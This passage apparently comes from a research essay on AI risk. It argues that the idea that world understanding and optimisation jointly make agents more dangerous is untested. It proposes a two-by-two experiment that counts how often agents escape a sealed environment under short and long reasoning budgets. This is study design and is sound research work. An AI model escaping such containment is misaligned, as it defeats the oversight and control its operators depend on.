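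The strict claim that every ingredient is necessary is also untested, because no case removes one ingredient and leaves the others in place. Testing whether world understanding and optimisation multiply would require changing them both separately and together, and no case does this. OpenAI could get close with its existing models by giving an older and a newer model short and long reasoning budgets, then counting how often agents escape a sealed environment in each of the four combinations. If the newer model escaped more often only when it had a long budget, that would be the first direct evidence that the combination is worse than its parts.
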